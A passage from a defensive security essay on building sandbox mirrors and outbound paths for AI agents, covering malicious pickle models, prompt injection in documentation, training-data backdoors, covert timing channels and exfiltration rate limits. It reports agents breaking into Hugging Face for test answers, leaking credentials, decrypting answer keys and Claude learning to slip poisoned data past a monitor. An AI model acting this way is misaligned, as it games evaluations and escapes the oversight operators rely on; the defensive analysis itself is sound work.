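Operators should also rebuild the mirror regularly from a master copy that the sandboxes can't reach. This removes altered packages and leftover messages, provided the new server starts from a clean system and doesn't reuse the old one's disk. Rebuilding doesn't remove the flaw that let an agent in, so operators have to find and fix that separately.

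Between rebuilds, any check for tampering should run on another machine. Zarov and colleagues rejected the idea of verifying their checking tools by hashing them inside the sandbox. They considered it circular, because an agent that controls the sandbox also controls the program that computes the hashes. Instead, they compare the files, from outside the sandbox, with a record made before the agent started. The same approach applies to a mirror, where the signed manifest can serve as the record.

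The machine that downloads packages from the registry also needs protection, because an attacker who controls it can alter every file before it enters. The Trivy case is a warning that a compromised security scanner on that machine could do the same damage. Keeping the signing key on a different machine helps only if that machine verifies the files before it signs. One way to verify them is to have two machines with different software download the same snapshot separately, and to sign the manifest only if the hashes match.

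## Datasets, model files and documents: content that acts on the model

Besides packages, agents need datasets, model files and documentation from a mirror. For these, a matching hash shows only that the file is the one its author published. Some of these files contain code, though few people think of them as programs. Others contain no code, but an agent may follow instructions it reads in them, and a model trained on them may learn behaviour its developer never intended.

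### Model files that run code

For years, the usual way to save a trained model was pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, but a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. The instructions can call almost any function, so a malicious file can run commands before anyone uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

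Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that describes arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format has no place for instructions, so loading a file can't run any. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a 100-megabyte limit on the header also stops malformed files from exhausting a machine's memory. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for models on Hugging Face's site (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026).

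Older pickle files remain common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Its lower figure therefore reflects less use of pickle in new models, not the removal of old files. Developers who convert a model often leave the pickle version next to the new one, so a mirror should copy only the safetensors file where both exist.

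For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch, the main library for building models, offers a restricted loader that permits only approved functions. It became the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki explains the change and cites an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training runs, partly by inserting malicious code into saved models. The restricted loader rejected at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, and some libraries switch it off so that their models will load. Even with the restriction on, a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code until PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026).

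Scanners leave the operator with many uncertain results. Qin and colleagues could get a result from Hugging Face's scanner for 8,859 suspected pickle files. The scanner labeled 21 of them "unsafe" and 2,998, about a third, "caution". On a test set, the same scanning tool wrongly flagged a quarter of the harmless models. The team's own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a larger test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but the team built that test, and attackers will eventually adapt to any widely used scanner.

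An operator can avoid relying on a scanner by converting the pickle file. A disposable machine with no credentials or outside connection loads it and writes the weights out as safetensors, and only the new file enters the mirror. If code in the pickle file compromises that machine, it can falsify the weights but can't put code into the safetensors format, which has no place for any. A guard that turns a spreadsheet into a plain table divides the work in the same way.

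Other files in a model's repository can be unsafe even when the weights are safe. Some models come with their own Python scripts, which run during loading if the user permits it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this kind of code and cites an earlier scan that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. The mirror should leave such scripts out or treat them as packages.

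### The dataset that opened Hugging Face

Processing a dataset can run code too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two weaknesses in its dataset processing, one in a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset and one in the handling of a dataset's configuration. Either could make a processing machine run the attacker's code. From there the agents took control of the underlying host, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

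Hugging Face's public library for loading datasets dropped support for loading scripts in version 4.0.0, and Hugging Face asks dataset authors to convert to a plain format such as Parquet, which stores tables. The change stopped GAIA, a test for AI assistants, from loading, as NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*. The reply was that nobody had yet had time to convert it. An operator should convert such datasets before they enter the mirror, because a dataset that won't load is another missing dependency for an agent to work around.

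### Instructions in ordinary text

An installer only stores a package's description, but an agent deciding how to use the package reads that description alongside the user's request, and models can't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from those they shouldn't. A package with harmless code can therefore still redirect an agent through its README file (the introductory page), its error messages or a comment in its source.

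Anthropic points out that every outside resource brings the risk of both malicious code and hidden instructions, and that the usual checks address only the code. Pinning the version of a connector (a tool that links an agent to an outside service), verifying its signature and reviewing its source code do not check the documents it will later fetch. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a README with hidden instructions into the model's context. Similarly, a mirror's server software, signatures and hashes can all be in order while the documentation it serves contains malicious instructions.

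Models have become fairly good at ignoring such instructions. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time. Repetition alone could explain the higher figure, because if each of 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% of cases. Newer models may do better.

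Many agents read the same files from a mirror, so even a low attack success rate matters. If 10,000 sessions each read one hostile document, a 0.1% success rate means about ten redirected agents. These successes would probably be concentrated in some of the documents, since a text that works once tends to work again. In Anthropic's own phishing exercise, one prompt worked in nearly every run, which shows how far a well-chosen text can exceed the average success rate.

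Operators can screen text before an agent reads it. Anthropic routes the results of tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can check them, and says a small, fast model is enough. It prefers live checks to reading logs afterwards, because a successful injection leaves a log entry that looks like any authorised request. With a mirror, nobody is waiting for the text, so the operator can run slower checks with several models before admitting the snapshot.

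Screening also removes material people need. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone noticed that internal agents read Slack, so the prompt could attack them. Anthropic added a distinctive marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text. Security documentation contains many such prompts, and a filter strict enough to remove them all would make the collection much less useful to an agent doing security work.

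Some hidden instructions target the software around the model. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project's files take effect before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the folder. The program read the project's settings, which can contain commands, without waiting for the user's answer. Anthropic has since changed it to wait. An agent that works unattended on mirrored source code may have nobody to answer the prompt, so the operator should make it ignore settings that come with a project.

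### Training data that changes behaviour

When an agent trains a model on a mirrored dataset, the data can affect the model's behaviour long after training ends. The usual worry is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so the model looks normal.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the behaviour did not appear with 100. Developers had previously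 assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A dataset can therefore be more than 99.999% clean and still be unsafe to train on. Filtering makes poisoning harder but does not rule it out. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 2,500 to get 250 through, which is still a tiny part of the training text.

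These results may not hold for the largest models, since thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, or for subtle changes in judgement, which are harder to plant and measure than gibberish. However, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate test with another planted behaviour, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

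Clean data can also strengthen a planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on poisoned examples, either alone or mixed with ordinary examples of a similar kind. In one test, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the trigger prompt. Training on the poisoned examples alone raised this to 6.7%, and adding the ordinary examples raised it to 15.7%. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. In another test, a model trained on the poisoned examples alone never answered in German. With enough clean data added, it did so 72% of the time when the trigger was present. The model probably learns when the planted behaviour applies by contrasting the poisoned examples with the ordinary ones.

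The team created its own poisoned examples and tested them on a small image classifier and two open language models of modest size. Nobody has shown the effect in a large model's main training. The effect is still a problem for anyone who inspects datasets one at a time as they enter a mirror. A dataset can pass every test by itself, including a trial training run, and become harmful when an agent combines it with another dataset that is harmless on its own.

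Automated monitors have a different weakness, which is that an attacker who can practise against one may learn to get past it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could get harmful training data past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. The data had to make a small research model misaligned without the monitor flagging it. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided, since the monitor is only one of several defences and a real attacker would not normally get to practise on it. That is a good reason to keep the screening system private and to return as little detail as possible about why it rejected a file, as the Australian guidance on guards advises.

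An operator can't inspect every combination of datasets in advance, but can record which datasets went into each model, screen the final mixture and test the trained model. A test may never include the trigger, so Biba's low-water mark is a sensible rule here too: other systems should trust the model no more than its least trustworthy training data. The same caution applies to a model someone else trained. Safetensors guarantees that loading the weights won't run code, but the weights themselves can contain a backdoor.

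### Answers to the test

Mirrored material can also spoil an evaluation even without an attacker. If the answers are in the sandbox, a capable agent may find them, and its score then measures searching more than the skill being tested.

Anthropic has seen Claude models look through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking so that it could decrypt the answer key. Encrypting the answers is therefore not enough if the agent can reach both the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it.

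The effect on scores can be large. In the coding tasks where some of Zarov and colleagues' agents fetched the finished code from GitHub, the average score over all 66 sessions was

(24 × 0.58 + 42 × 0.05) ÷ 66 ≈ 0.24,

almost five times the 0.05 that the other 42 sessions averaged. The true effect may be smaller, because the sessions that found answers may have involved easier tasks or better attempts.

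OpenAI says its agents broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. An agent doesn't need to break in if the operator has already copied the solutions into the sandbox. This can happen when an operator mirrors everything in a public dataset collection up to a certain date, because these collections include benchmarks.

Unlike in most cases, the operator here knows exactly what the unwanted content looks like. Searching the mirror for the known answers takes little effort and catches plain copies, but it misses paraphrases, encrypted files and later releases of a program that the agent is supposed to repair. A snapshot from before the answers were public avoids all of these, but it leaves out later security fixes. It may be better to apply the early date only to the project under test and its copies, and to keep its surrounding tools current. The answer key should stay on a separate machine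 that scores finished work.

None of this helps if the model learned the answers in training. An operator can at least find out how much the mirror affects scores by running some tasks with and without it. Legitimate documentation improves scores too, so a large difference is a reason to read the transcripts, not proof of cheating.

### How safe is a frozen, inspected mirror?

A mirror frozen at a known date and checked before use largely protects against an attacker who is watching a live agent. The owner of a live website can show an agent different text from the text a reviewer saw, change it after each visit, or lead the agent on one step at a time. A frozen page can't respond to anything, and if the sandbox has no return path, whoever wrote a hostile page doesn't learn that an agent has read it. Anthropic makes the same distinction between a tool installed locally at a fixed version,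 which can't change after review, and a remote service, which can change at any time.

Freezing does much less about content that someone planted before the copy was made.

| Content | What freezing prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model files and datasets | Replacement after inspection | Code that the inspection missed runs each time an agent loads the file |
| Documentation | Text that adapts to the agent | The agent follows instructions written in advance |
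| Training data | Additions after the snapshot | A model learns a behaviour planted earlier |
| Evaluation material | Access to answers published later | The agent finds answers published earlier |

A one-way path weakens poisoned training data least, because that attack never depended on a response from the agent. It weakens planted instructions more, but an attacker can still test a text against a publicly available model as often as they like and then publish the version that works best. The 0.1% figure for single attempts is therefore too optimistic for a mirror, even though the attacker can't revise the text once it is inside.

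Inspection helps more with some kinds of content than others. A program can fully check whether a file is valid safetensors, but it can't fully check what a document means or what a model will learn from a mixture of datasets.

A frozen mirror also gives every agent the same documents, so one planted text can mislead them all in the same way. But investigators can see exactly what each agent read, repeat the run and remove the file from the next snapshot, none of which is certain with a live page. For pages that anyone can edit, the operator can apply the waiting period used for packages and copy only text that has not changed for several days. This would catch vandalism that other readers reverse in that time, but not planted text that goes unnoticed for longer.

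### Defences that don't depend on recognising bad content

Since inspection will miss some of it, the operator also needs arrangements that limit the harm from a document nobody flagged.

One defence is to separate reading from acting. A reading agent with no other tools opens the untrusted document and returns facts in a fixed format to a second agent, which does the work and never sees the original. For example, if the second agent needs to know which version of a library supports some function, the reader returns a version number, and a simple program checks that the number is on the mirror's list. A hostile document can cause the reader to return the wrong version, but it can't pass on a command. This protection depends on the narrow format, because a reader that may return a free paragraph can include the hidden instruction in it. Anthropic suggests using sub-agents in this way, but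 warns that the method can backfire if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than raw text because it comes from its own sub-agent.

This works better for looking things up than for following a long tutorial, where the agent needs the text itself. For such tasks, the operator can restrict what the agent can do after reading. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it. Such restrictions also matter for datasets. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the malicious file first ran on a single processing machine, and most of the damage came from the credentials and internal systems that the agents could reach from there. The same file on an isolated machine with no credentials would probably have done very little.

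Disposable sandboxes limit how long a successful injected instruction lasts. For example, Claude's code execution on claude.ai runs in a container whose files last for one session. Agents that keep memories, settings or working folders between sessions are more exposed, because they reload any instruction stored there each time they start. A model trained on poisoned data can also outlast the sandbox it was trained in. The operator should therefore discard everything by default, carry over only the files the next task needs, and check those files in the same way as new material.

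Strong isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't see inside the virtual machine that confined the agent. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator who wants to see which document made an agent deviate from its task has to build that recording into the sandbox from the start and keep the records where the agent can't alter them.

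## Requests, acknowledgments and results going out

A path that only carries data inward is rarely enough. The agent sometimes needs a package that the mirror lacks, the sending machine needs confirmation that its files arrived, and somebody eventually has to collect the work. Each of these requires a return path, but the amount of data varies greatly. A delivery receipt can be a single bit, a request can be one name from a list, and a finished piece of software may take megabytes. Sending all of them over one general outbound connection would let a receipt carry as much data as the software, so it is better to build and limit the three paths separately.

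### Asking for a missing package

In May 2026, one of the agents at OpenAI created its own request path by leaving a note on the package service asking for a missing file. Operators can remove at least one reason for doing this by providing a narrow, approved way to make requests.

A request that picks one item from N can carry at most log₂ N bits. PyPI had 736,344 packages when piwheels counted them, so one package name can carry at most log₂ 736,344 ≈ 19.5 bits. An honest request reveals little except what the task is about, but the bound holds even if the agent is dishonest, so the operator doesn't have to guess how it might misuse the path.

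The table applies the bound to four designs.

| Design | What the agent sends | Most it can carry | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mirror | Nothing | 0 bits | Nothing newer than the snapshot |
| Fixed menu of 16 options | One choice per task | 4 bits per task | Somebody has to guess which bundles will be useful |
| Daily batch of up to 20 names | A sorted list, which a person reviews | About 329 bits per day | A wait of up to a day, and the reviewer's time |
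| Live lookups | A name whenever it likes | 19.5 bits per lookup, plus timing | No natural limit on the number of lookups |

With a fixed menu, the operator prepares bundles in advance, such as one for statistics and one for image processing, and the agent sends only the 4-bit number of the bundle it wants. If the operator picks the bundle based on the task description before the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to send a request.

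For a daily batch, the agent adds names to a list during the day. At a fixed time, a program that the agent can't change discards any name that isn't in the registry's index, removes duplicates and sorts the list alphabetically, because the order of the names can carry information. Twenty names in an order the agent chooses could carry about 390 bits, and sorting removes log₂ 20! ≈ 61 of those, leaving about 329. A person then checks whether each package makes sense for the task. This check probably reduces the capacity well below 329 bits, though nobody can say by how much.

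The request form should have no space for an explanation. An explanation written by the agent can carry far more information out of the sandbox than the package names can, and it gives the agent a chance to persuade the reviewer. A reviewer who wants to know why a task needs a package can look at the task.

How a request is filled also determines who sees it. If the operator keeps a complete copy of the registry just outside the sandbox's boundary, staff can fill requests from that copy without any other organisation learning what the agent asked for. If they download each requested package from PyPI, the organisation that runs it learns the package's name.

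Live lookups are the most convenient design and the hardest to limit. The operator can restrict how often the agent asks and forward only exact package names, but the log₂ N bound covers only what well-formed requests reveal, not requests that exploit a flaw in the server, which is how OpenAI's agents got out. The software that answers live lookups is probably a bigger risk than the information in the requests.

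### Confirming that a file arrived

Ordinary acknowledgments would tell a sender whether its file arrived, but they open a return path. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed a compromise. The paper deals with a less secret system sending data to a more secret one, which corresponds to an outside machine sending packages to a sandbox that holds secrets.

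Normally, a device between the two sides stores each message in a buffer (temporary storage) and passes it on when the receiver is ready. While the buffer has room, the sender gets its acknowledgment at once. When the buffer is full, the sender has to wait for the receiver to take a message out. Malicious software on the receiving side could then pass information out by varying how quickly it takes messages. Checking the contents of the acknowledgments wouldn't stop this, because the information is in their timing.

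The Pump also has a buffer, but it separates the two sets of acknowledgments:

1. The sender passes a message to the Pump and waits.
2. The Pump puts the message in its buffer, waits for a random time and sends an acknowledgment.
3. Separately, the Pump delivers the message to the receiver and keeps its copy until the receiver acknowledges it.
4. The Pump records how long the receiver took, and uses the average of its last m reply times to set the random delays for the sender.

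The average delay that the Pump adds is

A = H − O − qs,

where H is the receiver's recent average reply time, O is the fixed time that any acknowledgment takes, q is the probability that the buffer is full, and s is the average wait for a space when it is. This makes the sender's average wait about equal to the receiver's. The buffer therefore seldom fills, and the sender sees only a smoothed and randomised version of what the receiver does. The delays cost almost nothing in normal use, because a sender can't outpace its receiver for long anyway. A receiver that deliberately slows down also slows the acknowledgments, and with them any covert channel.

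The Pump is also reliable. If its buffer is in storage that survives a power cut and each message has a number, a sender can resend a message after a crash and the Pump will detect the duplicate.

Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity of the timing channel at 1/O for an ordinary buffered link and 1/(nO) for the Pump, where O is the minimum time an acknowledgment takes and n is the number of messages the buffer holds. For example, if O is one millisecond, the ordinary link could leak up to 1,000 bits per second. A Pump with room for 1,000 messages would reduce that to 1 bit per second, provided that its moving average covers at least 1,000 replies.

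The Navy put the design to use. According to *The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, the laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004 and the Navy accredited it as part of a cross-domain solution. About 60 were in use at the time of the slides, and the price for Defense Department customers was $3,000. A one-terabyte dataset would have taken at least 22 hours to transfer over the hardware's 100-megabit-per-second network connection.

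### Is the Pump's limit reliable?

The main technical criticism of the Pump is that its behaviour is hard to predict exactly. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997) called it "very hard to analyze" in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*. The original paper gives this criticism some support. Kang and Moskowitz wrote that a full analysis of one way of misusing the moving average would be quite complicated, and they offered the bound as their judgement without proving it.

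Ogurtsov and colleagues designed a Quantized Pump with one trusted process on each side. The process on the receiving side sends back only one bit every T seconds, so the covert channel can't exceed 1/T bits per second. The bit tells the sending side to speed up or slow down, and a buffer holds the data that arrives before the sending side adjusts.

They tested three rules for what the bit means. The table gives each rule's throughput relative to a simple buffered link, and the largest buffer it could need according to their formulas. The buffer sizes assume one bit per second, a top speed of 100 megabytes per second and speed increases of 1 megabyte per second.

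| What a "slow down" bit does | Throughput | Largest buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the speed by one step | 100% | 5,050 MB |
| Reduces the speed by twice as much as the time before | 90% | About 573 MB |
| Stops the flow | 45% | 100 MB |

A five-gigabyte buffer was very expensive in 1997 but is cheap now, so the rule with full throughput looks like the best choice.

Later researchers found ways to analyse the original Pump. *Automatic Covert Channel Analysis of a Multilevel Secure Component* (2004) used an automated checker to compute the probability of a security violation over time for various configurations. Aldini and Bernardo (2004), in *An Integrated View of Security Analysis and Performance Evaluation*, also used the Pump as their test case and argued that real systems have unavoidable leaks that must be quantified. This work weakens the complaint that the Pump can't be analysed,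 but a design with an obvious limit is still easier to check and harder to misconfigure.

An operator who fills a package mirror once a day needs much less outbound capacity than either design provides. The receiving machine can send one bit at a fixed time each day to report whether the whole snapshot arrived intact, and the sender can repeat the transfer if it didn't. Agents should not be able to reach the receiving machine, since they might interfere with the transfer and so choose the bit's value.

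Sending even this small signal over a wire gives up part of a diode's guarantee, because some hardware then carries information outward. An employee could instead read the result from a screen inside and tell a colleague outside, which is slow but good enough for one bit per day.

### What the old US thresholds allow

The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the US Defense Department adopted as a standard in December 1985, gave guidance on how slow a covert channel had to be for an operator to ignore it. The criteria called a channel of more than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as an ordinary terminal displayed text. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system was also supposed to be able to log the use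 of any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

These figures were a compromise between secrecy and performance, since slowing a covert channel often slows legitimate users too. They were not based on a study of how much damage a leak of a given size would do. The table shows how long it would take to leak a 96-bit password (16 random characters from a set of 64) and a 2-terabyte model at each rate.

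| Rate | Password | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1 second | About 5,000 years |
| 1 bit per second | 1 minute 36 seconds | About 500,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 16 minutes | About 5 million years |

Live package lookups can easily exceed the middle rate. At 19.5 bits per name, an agent that makes one lookup every 20 seconds can send out almost 1 bit per second.

In practice, all three limits fully protect the weights, but none protects the password. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) explained in *Covert Channels* that capacity, the usual measure of a channel, does not show this difference because it is a long-run average and so describes the leakage of a very long message. They imagined a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers a 4-bit message without error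 in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of time.

They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The designer decides how long a leaked message may be, how much time it may take and how accurately it may arrive. For the 96-bit password and a week-long task, the total leak must stay below 96 bits in 604,800 seconds, or one bit every 105 minutes. That is 6,300 times slower than the rate the old criteria accepted in most settings. Accuracy matters because a partial leak can be nearly as bad as a complete one. Someone who learns 80 of the 96 bits has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities left to try.

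Few operators could keep every outbound path that slow, so it is more practical to keep short secrets out of the sandbox or make them expire quickly. Claude Cowork does both. Anthropic leaves the user's credentials on the host computer and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

### Outbound limits at AI companies

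AI companies have adopted rate limits mainly to protect model weights. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the stricter protections Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included restricting outbound network traffic. Because the weights are so large, Anthropic expected to reach limits low enough that even an attacker who had largely taken over its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

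This makes the right limit depend on how quickly the company detects a theft. If a model has W bits and the company needs t seconds to notice, the total outbound rate has to stay below W/t. For 2 terabytes and a detection time of 30 days, that is

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 6 megabits per second.

The limit has to cover all outbound connections together, because an attacker can use several at once. The limit also has to be lower for a smaller model, or for one that an attacker can compress before taking. Faster detection helps as much as a stricter limit. A company that noticed within three days could allow ten times the traffic.

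The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, among others. It does not cover state attackers who target the company with new methods, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process weights. Neither list includes an AI model acting on its own, but a limit on traffic works the same way whoever sends the data. The Security Level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and calls for hardware to enforce such a limit.

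Rate limits do much less to prevent the kind of harm seen in the 2026 incidents. On July 10, an agent at OpenAI found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents. A list like that probably fits in a kilobyte, which a cap of 6 megabits per second would let through in less than two milliseconds. Agents used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, and eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that process datasets.

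Commands are short too. A 50-character instruction takes 400 bits, so it would get out in under seven minutes even at 1 bit per second. Sometimes a single bit can do harm. If a company releases a model whenever an evaluation reports "pass", an agent that can falsify that result can change whether the company releases the model.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a US government guide, makes a similar point about integrity. In its example, an untrusted bill-paying program takes hidden input from a less trusted user and prints cheques it shouldn't. The harm depends on what the program does with the input, so limiting how fast the input arrives would help very little.

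### Collecting the work

The results path usually carries the most data and the most varied contents. How strictly an operator can limit it depends on what the task produces.

| Result | A reasonable format | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on 898 tasks | One bit per task | 112 bytes |
| A table of measurements | Rows that a guard checks against a schema | Kilobytes |
| A change to a program | A list of edits to named files | Kilobytes to megabytes |
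| A written report | Plain text with a maximum length | Tens of kilobytes |

A score is the easiest result to protect, especially if a separate machine calculates it from the agent's finished work. The agent can then affect the score only through the quality of that work, unless it can fool the scoring program. This arrangement is close to the masking that Lampson proposed for confined programs. The operator can also release results at fixed times and pad every file to the same length, so that neither timing nor size carries information.

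Scores alone are often not enough, because researchers want to know how the agent got them. Transcripts are long and free-form, so they are poorly suited to an automatic outbound path. It is safer to keep them inside the boundary and let researchers read them there. Researchers will still carry out what they remember, but that is much less data than the transcripts contain.

For government networks classified Confidential or higher, GCSB's manual requires "trusted sources" to authorise all data leaving a security domain and agencies to log it. Trusted sources are individuals on a strictly limited list that the accreditation authority approves. An AI company could easily copy this rule for its riskiest sandboxes. If a reviewer makes a mistake, investigators can later use the log to see what left and who approved it.

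### Review wears out

Human review doesn't scale to thousands of results. If agents finish 1,000 tasks a day and each result takes five minutes to check, the operator needs about ten full-time reviewers. Checking a random 5% would take one person about half a day, but if ten of the 1,000 results were harmful, the sample would have only a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of including at least one.

People also pay less attention as the number of decisions grows, which helps explain why users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic found that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people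 run several agents at once. It works even less well for exports, because a user can't stop a file that has already left the sandbox.

Automated checks can reduce the amount of work people have to review. Claude Code has an "auto mode" that approves safer actions without asking, and Anthropic says it catches about 83% of overeager behaviour before the action takes place, which still leaves roughly one case in six. An operator could use such a check to sort results, so that people can focus on those that are unusual or would do the most harm if they were bad.

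The limits on what a reviewer can approve also matter. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies, so a tired user can let a command run unconfined with one click. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could make an exception. A results path can work the same way if the exporter accepts only certain formats and has no override. A tired reviewer can then still approve a bad table, but can't release an executable file.

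### When a trusted program opens the agent's files

A file that leaves the sandbox can do damage when someone opens it, even if it contains no secrets. An editor may read settings from a project folder, a build tool may run scripts it finds there, and a spreadsheet program may offer to run macros. Because these programs run outside the sandbox, a file that was harmless inside it can take effect with the user's permissions.

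The flaws in how Claude Code loaded project settings were of this kind. The files in that case came from a stranger's project, but an agent that can write to a folder could leave similar files behind. Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet, even when the files are on the user's own disk.

A folder that the sandbox shares with the user's computer is also a results path. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. The last setting still lets the agent add new files. A link inside the shared folder can also point to a file outside it, so Anthropic warns that software must work out where a link leads before it checks whether that location is allowed.

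The safest approach is to treat the agent's output like a download from an unknown sender. The exporter can pass only the file types the task needs and leave out settings, links and hidden files. For a program, it can export only the edits to source files named in the task. A fresh sandbox with no credentials can then build and test the result, so that any script the agent left behind can do little harm.

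The machine that publishes software should not pick up the agent's work automatically. Someone who has seen the edits and the test results should first make a separate decision to publish it. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve a malicious release, which the project's pipeline then signed and published.
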